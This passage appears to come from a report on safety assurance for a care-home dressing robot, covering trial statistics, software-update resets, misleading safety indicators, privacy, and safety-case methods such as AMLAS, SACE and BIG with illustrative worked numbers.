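Each of the 12 participants went through 14 trials with the final controller, one for each combination of seven movements and two garments. A person's shoulder is about as flexible in the first trial as in the other 13, so the trials provide a lot of evidence about how the controller works with these 12 people but little about how it would work with anyone else.

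The formula for homes also applies to people. The correlation between one person's trials is unknown. If it were 0.5, the 168 trials would be equivalent to about 22 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 1.8% to about 13%. If injury depended entirely on the person, there would be only 12 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of people injured would be 22%. This last figure is calculated exactly because the rule of three is too rough for so few observations.

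Sun and colleagues have the same problem, with 252 trials on nine people. More trials with the same volunteers would help little.

Each group of residents also needs a separate calculation. If one dressing in ten involves a resident with a contracture, 300,000 dressings without an injury include only 30,000 for this group. The bound for them is therefore 1 in 10,000, which is ten times weaker than the bound for all residents.

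### When does a software update reset the count?

A record of 300,000 safe dressings is evidence about the software version that performed them, but it may not apply to a later version. UL 4600 therefore requires manufacturers to record which software version each piece of indicator data belongs to, and to consider after an update whether the indicators need changing.

Whether the count goes back to zero depends on the claim:

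| Change | Claims about dressing injuries | Claims about the force limit |
|---|---|---|
| New wording on the screen | Continue, if tests confirm that movement is unaffected | Continue |
| Retrained controller, new camera software or a new hosted model | Reset | Continue if the force monitor and the hardware are unchanged and still pass their tests |
| New force monitor, gripper or motor settings | Reset | Reset |
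| New type of resident or garment | Start a separate count | Continue only if the force tests cover the new case |

The injury count has to restart from zero after the robot is retrained, because an update can improve average performance and still make one movement much worse, as happened in simulations by Hao and colleagues. The old data remain useful for comparison, but they cannot count as experience with the new version.

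Frequent updates therefore limit how low a rate the record can support. A hundred homes perform about 240,000 dressings a month. If the manufacturer retrains the controller every month, the record from those homes never supports a rate below 1 in 80,000, however many years the robots have been in service. For a single home, the limit would be 1 in 800.

Releasing a new version in stages reduces the risk. The manufacturer could first install it in five homes, where the robots would perform 2,800 dressings in a week. If no one were injured, the upper bound on the injury rate would still be only about 0.1% per dressing, but there would be plenty of data on force readings and safety-filter interventions. If either got worse, the other 95 homes would keep the old version.

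### How indicators can mislead

#### Missing reports

Nursing homes often fail to report even serious injuries. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* checked nursing homes' reports against Medicare hospital claims. The 43% refers to falls that put a resident in hospital, which are hard to overlook. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* found that nursing homes reported only 60% of 98,669 such falls and 67.7% of hospital stays for severe pressure ulcers. Minor injuries, such as a bruise from a sleeve, are much less likely to be recorded in any database.

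Better reporting can also make care look worse. If a home that reported 57% of its serious falls starts reporting all of them, its recorded rate rises by 75% with no change in the actual rate.

A robot's log provides a second record of snags that does not depend on anyone's memory. Suppose that in one month the log shows 40 snags and staff report 25, and that 20 appear in both. Staff reported half of the snags in the log. If they also reported half of all snags, there were about 50, and about five are in neither record. This gives the home a rough idea of how many snags go unrecorded, though the estimate will be too low if bad snags are more likely to appear in both records.

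#### Targets

The US homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that HHS OIG examined. HHS OIG concludes that low rates on the government's comparison website probably reflect missing reports rather than fewer falls. Homes have a reason to under-report because families use the website to choose a home.

Indicators for a robot could go wrong in the same way. If a manager promises head office fewer takeovers, care workers may wait longer to step in when the robot has trouble with a sleeve. A target for reducing refusals could encourage staff to coax residents or stop recording their refusals. A manufacturer can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but this also delays real alarms.

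Indicators are more useful when read together. A fall in takeovers is a good sign only if recovery times and signs of distress have not risen. A month without near-miss reports should concern a manager if the force log has not changed, because near misses may be going unreported.

Long lists of indicators also cause problems. *Safety Performance Indicators*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that irrelevant indicators draw attention away from real risks and leave managers driven by numbers, and that small organisations may need very few. Twelve indicators are probably too many for a care-home manager to follow every week. The manufacturer could monitor the force and filter data, while the home tracks injuries, near misses, refusals and recovery times.

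#### Early indicators that do not predict injury

Fewer force exceedances may not mean fewer injuries. A seam can tear fragile skin at 6 newtons, which is below every force threshold in the table. If high force occurs in 10% of all dressings and also in 10% of the dressings that cause a skin tear, then high force does not help predict a skin tear.

Good protection makes the link between high force and injury harder to find. If the robot slackens the sleeve every time the force rises, that response will prevent most of the injuries that high forces would otherwise cause. A weak link therefore does not show that the force limit is unnecessary.

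Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. Three of their checks would suit care homes:

- An injury occurs although no early indicator crossed its threshold. The home needs another indicator, perhaps for garment seams or for the angle of the shoulder.
- The same threshold is crossed again before anyone has explained the first time. The investigators cannot keep up, so the home should restrict the robot now.
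- The threshold is crossed again after the fix. The fix did not work.

One home will have too few injuries to test whether its early indicators predict them, which is another reason to pool data.

### Reporting, privacy and access

The Campbell Institute (2025), which studies workplace safety, found that non-punitive reporting and shared accountability help organisations to keep using early indicators.

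A near-miss report should be quick to complete. The robot can fill in the time, the software version, the garment and the forces, so that the care worker only has to choose what happened and where on the body. In the English app, the field for how badly a resident was hurt was optional, and staff left it blank for 36% of falls. A required field with a "not known yet" option and a reminder the next day would be better. The system also has to record every uneventful dressing so that the home can calculate rates.

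All this recording intrudes on residents' privacy. A log of dressing sessions records when a resident was undressed, how far they can lift an arm and how often they became upset. After a year, it would also show how their dementia had progressed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend storing summaries instead of raw recordings, keeping data for a short time and limiting access by role. They also suggest counting how often people mute, pause or opt out of a system, which would show whether the monitoring is unwelcome.

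If the robot erases its depth recordings after each session, as an earlier constraint required, investigators cannot find out what the camera showed before a snag. As a compromise, the robot could keep the last 30 seconds of depth data only when a serious trigger fires, and delete them when the investigation ends. The resident, or whoever can lawfully decide for them, should know about this exception before the robot is first used.

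Different people need different parts of the data:

- **Residents and their representatives** should be able to see the resident's own record in plain language, including every injury and refusal.
- **Care workers** need the alerts for the people they are dressing, and should hear what changed after they reported something.
- **The home's manager** needs all the indicators for the home, but not a ranking of individual care workers.
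- **The manufacturer** needs force logs, filter logs and software versions from every home, without residents' names.
- **Regulators** need serious injuries promptly, and pooled results for each software version.

An independent body should hold the pooled data, because manufacturers have an interest in how the data look. Loughborough University describes a report that proposes a national monitoring system, which could hold the data if it also covered care homes. The report also recommends creating a way to resolve users' complaints, which would reveal problems that sensors don't record.

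Data without names can still identify people. In a home with 80 residents, "underweight, over 90, with a contracture in the left arm" may describe only one woman. The home should therefore share results by resident group externally only as part of a larger pool, but its own staff can use the detailed results to decide whether the robot should dress a particular resident.

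## What would a safety argument have to show?

A care home with good force logs and skin checks still has to decide whether they justify letting the robot dress anyone. A safety case sets out the argument for that decision. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show how it meets that goal. This approach suits care robots because there is no agreed test yet for a robot that dresses people.

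### Claims, reasons, evidence and doubts

The force limit on the sleeve can serve as a small example, with invented test results:

- Claim: the pull on the sleeve never passes 35 newtons.
- Reason: a separate force monitor slackens the sleeve in time, whatever the learned controller commands.
- Evidence: in 1,000 tests, a motor jerked a dummy arm back and the pull peaked at 31 newtons.
- Doubts: anything that would make the claim false, the evidence unreliable or the reason insufficient.

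Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters. A single test that reached 38 newtons would refute the claim. A badly calibrated sensor would make the evidence unreliable. The conclusion could also fail to follow even if all 1,000 results are correct, because the dummy's elbow is smooth plastic and a real elbow catches harder in a woollen sleeve. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of doubt because every test passed.

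In a full safety case, the top claim rests on smaller claims, which are broken down further until evidence directly supports each of the smallest claims. Engineers often draw this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows. A black square marks a point that needs a separate argument for why it can be trusted, such as the list of hazards.

### AMLAS, for the learned controller

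The University of York has published methods for building such arguments for AI. AMLAS, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, covers one learned component at a time. It has six stages, shown here for the sleeve:

1. Scope. Engineers decide what the controller has to get right. If a force monitor already limits the pull, the controller needs less proof on that point.
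2. Requirements. "Do not pull on a bent elbow" becomes something measurable, such as "locate a covered elbow to within 3 centimetres, in any bedroom light".
3. Data. The examples have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The guidance mentions a kidney-failure model whose training data came 93.6% from men.
4. Learning. The team trains the model and records its choices.
5. Verification. Testers use data that played no part in development.
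6. Deployment. The team tests the model inside the whole robot and logs its errors.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The benefit is that the team can trace how training addresses a hazard. Habli and colleagues describe a model for treating sepsis that recommended a sudden large change in drug dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The team added a penalty for such changes and retrained the model, which cut the figure to 8%. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, but the training now accounted for the hazard. In the dressing study by Hao and colleagues, the force penalty used in training stopped growing at 8 newtons, so exceeding a constraint of 35 newtons brought no further penalty.

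AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of examples, such as the controller by Sun and colleagues. For trial-and-error learning, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training and testing. An independent team writes the final test plan, which the developers do not see while they work. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

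| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent tests, random starts | Independent tests, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage. A dressing robot also needs tests that begin where trouble is likely, such as with the sleeve already at a bent elbow.

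Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. The original requirement was that the vehicle never spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the average can be 15.5 even if many missions exceed that limit. Similarly, a manufacturer who reports an average pull of 12 newtons has not shown that the pull stayed below 35. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is also compatible with a true rate of about 57%.

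*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an automatic braking system for avoiding pedestrians and reports that the method produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. A small robotics firm would have to produce a similar set for the dressing controller alone, and would then still have to assess the robot's use in the bedroom.

### SACE, for the robot in its surroundings

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole autonomous system in the place where it works. Its eight stages run from operating conditions and hazardous scenarios, through safety requirements, design and failures, to verification, including a separate stage for what happens when the robot leaves its operating conditions.

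For each decision, the method compares the real situation with the robot's estimate of it. When the robot is pulling on a sleeve, the resident's elbow may be straight or bent, the controller may register either, and the robot may keep pulling, slow down, slacken the sleeve or ask for help. The dangerous combination is a bent elbow, a controller that registers it as straight, and a robot that keeps pulling. Checking every combination also reveals less obvious problems. For example, if the controller registers a straight elbow as bent, the robot may stop repeatedly and leave the resident half-dressed.

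SACE calls for an explanation of how a system detects that it is about to leave its operating conditions. The system often can't measure a condition directly and needs a stand-in. In one of the guidance's examples, a car approved only up to a certain intensity of rain uses its windscreen-wiper sensor to estimate that intensity. A dressing robot has no sensor for fragile skin, so the stand-in would be a nurse's entry that morning. The guidance also recommends a margin for error. If tests show the robot is safe for residents who can lift an arm to 60 degrees, it might start only for those who can reach 70.

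A robot can respond to some faults by restricting itself to a smaller set of operating conditions. For example, a robot that loses its depth camera could keep holding a garment for the care worker but stop pulling sleeves onto a resident's arms.

The robot could also hand control to a person, but the guidance casts doubt on this option. It cites driving experiments in which people took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. Freeing a sleeve is a different task, but the snag in the earlier example left 0.2 seconds to respond. A care worker in the room can therefore help after the robot has slackened the sleeve, but cannot protect against the pull itself.

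SACE covers only the work done before the robot goes into service, so a care home needs something else for the years afterwards. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

### BIG, for the people affected

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places AMLAS and SACE under an ethical argument. It also has a separate branch for general-purpose models, which a robot that takes spoken requests would need.

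The ethical part of the argument comes from *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). The pattern's top claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected. A developer has to show, among other things, that no group carries risk without benefit and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

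Habli and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps a person dress in a private home. Because its user is partly undressed, the robot also controls the heating, lighting and curtains. Its rules can conflict. Closing the curtains protects privacy, but the person may want to look out of the window. A remote support team that checks whether the robot is working may also see the user. To make the safety argument, the developer has to write down which rule takes priority and why.

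This is the right scope, but developers rarely achieve it. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from York's own programme and found that only one, on ambulance calls, used a method for studying the wider work system. For a dressing robot, studying that system would mean watching a morning shift before writing a claim that depends on the care worker staying in the room.

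### A safety case for one sleeve

The top claim could read: "The robot is acceptably safe when it pulls one cardigan sleeve onto a selected, seated resident in the resident's room, with a trained care worker within arm's reach." Selected residents are those who can hold out an arm and say "stop", and who have no recent skin tear, severe contracture, tube or drip.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What exists now | Strongest doubt |
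|---|---|---|---|
| The robot works only within its operating conditions. | Entry criteria, a check every morning, and a lock that prevents a start without one | Published risk factors for skin tears, and SACE's advice on boundaries | A shoulder stiffens overnight and nobody notices. |
| The hazards are known, and each has a tested constraint. | An analysis of this task in this home, with residents and staff taking part | A 2021 analysis that lists 146 robot and user errors | The list omits something ordinary, such as a wristwatch under the sleeve. |
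| Contact stays tolerable. | Limits on force, shear and joint angle from skilled human care, with measurements at the skin | Industrial limits for healthy adults, and force bands that Rafiq and colleagues derived from seven healthy people | A seam tears fragile skin at a force far below the limit. |
| The learned controller performs across all selected residents. | Results for each body type, movement and garment, from people who took no part in training | Final tests with 12 volunteers under 40 and nine of unstated age | A tired arm sinks, which is where one controller did worst. |
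| Faults end in a safe state. | Snag tests with the software frozen and the power cut, and care workers who free the sleeve without coaching | Robot recovery from 20 of 23 serious snags, with two healthy participants | The arm takes too long to give way while the resident pulls. |
| Monitoring would reveal a failure. | A baseline from before the robot arrived, skin checks, force logs and pooled data | Indicator methods from self-driving cars, and patchy injury records in care homes | A bruise appears a day later and nobody connects it with the robot. |

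Some of these claims can fail without causing injury if others hold. If the controller misjudges where a resident's elbow is, the force limit can still prevent an injury. But if the morning check misses a resident with very fragile skin, the force limit will be too high for that resident, because the engineers set it for sturdier people. The claims about operating conditions and tolerable contact therefore both have to hold. Monitoring cannot prevent the first injury, but it can shorten the time before someone switches the robot off.

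Engineers could produce most of the evidence on hazards and faults now by testing with dummies and a few care workers, but not all have started. The two-robot dressing study *Do You Need a Hand?*, for example, leaves the safety analysis of the overall system to future work.

The evidence on contact and on the learned controller is harder to get because it has to come from trials with residents, and the developer has to show that the robot is safe for residents before those trials can begin. The developer can solve this by writing a separate safety case for each stage of testing, starting with a much narrower claim such as "acceptably safe for 20 selected residents with a researcher at the robot's side".

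### Safe compared with what?

"Acceptably safe" in the top claim is still undefined. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats comparison with something else as one type of safety argument, alongside risk analysis and compliance with standards. For the sleeve, the obvious comparison is with a care worker's hands.

Suppose a group of homes carries out 10,000 dressings, 1,000 of them with residents who have fragile skin. The numbers of skin tears are invented:

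| | Everyone dressed by hand | Robot for everyone | Robot only for residents with sturdier skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tears in 9,000 dressings, sturdier skin | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Tears in 1,000 dressings, fragile skin | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 17 | 13 |

The same robot gets a different verdict under each standard:

- Zero harm: the robot fails. So does dressing by hand, so a home that applied this standard only to the robot would keep the 19 tears it already has.
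- No more harm than from human carers: the robot passes on average, with 17 tears against 19. It fails for residents with fragile skin, who have 14 instead of 10.
- Risk as low as reasonably practicable: using the robot for everyone fails, because staff could prevent four tears by dressing the fragile group themselves.

The last verdict depends on the money, time and trouble needed to reduce the risk. British courts expect a measure to be taken unless these are grossly out of proportion to the risk. If a care worker is in the room anyway, dressing the fragile group by hand takes very little extra staff time. If the robot worked alone and each dressing by hand took five minutes of staff time, preventing four skin tears would take about 83 hours. I would still expect a home to do it, but the decision would be less clear-cut.

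Comparing the robot with a human also requires specifying which care worker is the benchmark. According to the SACE guidance, the UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority. For dressing, an experienced care worker who is not rushed is a better benchmark than the average standard on rushed mornings, because that average would give the worst-staffed homes the easiest standard to meet.

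Nobody can yet properly test the claim that a robot is "no worse than a carer", because there are no figures for skin tears caused by sleeves for either robots or carers. The skin-tear rates from Australia, Canada and Berlin cover all causes and do not show how many tears come from sleeves.

A sensible standard would require that no group of residents does worse with the robot than with careful human dressing, and then that the remaining risk is reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. The target can stay at zero for events the robot should never cause, such as continuing to pull on a garment after the resident refuses.

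#### Benefits to staff and risks to residents

If the robot saves two minutes per dressing, a home with 20 residents saves 40 minutes each morning. Staff could spend that time helping residents walk to breakfast, so that the people who carry the risk also benefit. If the home instead cuts 40 minutes from the rota, the owner gets the benefit while residents still carry the risk. Under the BIG argument, developers should rule out this kind of arrangement.

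The safety argument should also cover harm to staff. A care worker who dresses 20 people a day may have a bad shoulder. The home could also argue that exhausted staff are bad for residents, but it would need evidence, such as a record of how staff used any time the robot saved.

It makes sense to check risks and benefits for each group of residents before counting any benefit to staff. Staff benefits can then settle the choice between two options that are equally safe for residents, but they cannot justify a higher injury rate. One exception is a resident who understands and accepts a small extra risk, perhaps because they would rather have a machine than a stranger help them dress.

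The SACE guidance notes that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the ones who bear it. In a care home, engineers and managers approve the robot, but residents are exposed to its risks. Those who approve it should at least write down their reasons plainly enough for residents and their families to understand and challenge them.

### From dummy arm to wider use

The table gives one possible route for the sleeve. The numbers are illustrative.

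| Stage | Who takes part | Move on if | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy arm | Nobody. 3,000 snags, with every garment and several kinds of fault | No pull passes the limit | Any pull passes it. Fix the cause and repeat the whole set. |
| Healthy volunteers | 60 people, half of them over 65, who also act out 300 refusals | No injury, and the sleeve slackens at every refusal | An injury or a pull above the limit sends the robot back to the dummy arm. |
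| First residents | 20 selected residents, with a care worker and a researcher | No injury from the robot in 600 dressings, and fewer than 10 takeovers per 100 | Any tear or sign of distress stops the trial for that resident. A fracture or missed refusal stops it for everyone. |
| Comparison trial | 560 selected residents, half of them dressed by hand | No group has more tears than with dressing by hand | A clear rise in any group removes that group and reopens the force limits. |
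| Wider use | More homes, then new garments or residents, one change at a time | The indicators stay within their thresholds for three months | A crossed threshold returns the robot to the last conditions that worked. |

By the rule of three, 3,000 snag tests without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.1% on similar snags. If the robot missed none of the 300 acted refusals, that would support a missed-refusal rate below 1%, but only for refusals like the acted ones.

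The stage with 20 residents is meant to find major problems while a researcher can still reach the switch. It cannot show that the robot is as safe as a care worker. Skin checks before and after each dressing show which tears the robot may have caused.

The comparison trial is larger because, by the earlier estimate, it takes about 280 residents in each group to detect even a large rise in skin tears. The trial could miss a smaller rise, so the claim "no more tears than by hand" has to remain open during wider use.

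The rules only work if the developer writes them down before each stage and somebody else applies them. After two years of work and 599 good dressings, almost anyone could find a reason to discount a failure on the 600th. A retrained controller also goes back to testing on the dummy arm. It may move through the later stages faster if the force monitor and hardware are unchanged, but it should not skip the tests with volunteers.

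### Do safety cases work?

Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that there is little robust evidence that this regulatory approach works. Industries have adopted it largely because it seems sensible.

A safety case invites confirmation bias, because its writer sets out to show that the robot is safe and will tend to notice the evidence that agrees. The best-known failure is the safety case for the RAF Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe after decades of flying, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. People could easily treat the safety case for a cobot arm the same way if the arm has been used in factories for 20 years.

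Independent review helps, especially if the reviewers can run their own tests. Imrie and colleagues used a hidden test plan, which is a good model because developers cannot tune a controller to tests they have not seen. But two engineers may overlook the same problems, so at least one reviewer should be someone whose job includes dressing residents.

A more direct remedy is to pay people to try to prove the claims wrong. They could test them with thick cardigans, sweaty arms, a resident who falls asleep halfway through, or a care worker who props the door open and leaves. Each doubt then goes on a list, either with the evidence that settled it or marked as open. I would worry more about a safety case that listed no open doubts than about one that listed several.

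Even honest developers can produce a safety case that complies only on paper. With 34 pieces of evidence for the learned component and many more for the whole robot, a team can spend its time filling in the argument pattern without ever asking whether the argument is sound. Care-home managers will not read a file of that size. They need a page or two covering the main safety claim, the operating conditions, the unresolved doubts and the events that require switching the robot off.

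A safety argument would also have to show how sure the developer is of each claim, which a diagram of claims does not show. Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the six claims about the sleeve. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. Such confidence figures are also usually guesses. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that assurance for AI-based systems still falls short of the level expected of conventional safety-critical systems.

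Rough numbers can show the team where to work next, although multiplying guesses together will not close those gaps. If the team is 99% sure about the safe state and 60% sure about tolerable contact, another month of snag tests is a poor use of its time.

Finally, a safety case can be out of date by the time the robot arrives. Habli and colleagues want it to be a living argument that changes with new evidence, which for the sleeve means linking each claim to an indicator and a named person. But if the team raises a threshold every time it is crossed, the robot gets more dangerous even though the argument is up to date. Any change that loosens a limit should therefore need the same independent review as the original case, while staff should be able to tighten a limit immediately.
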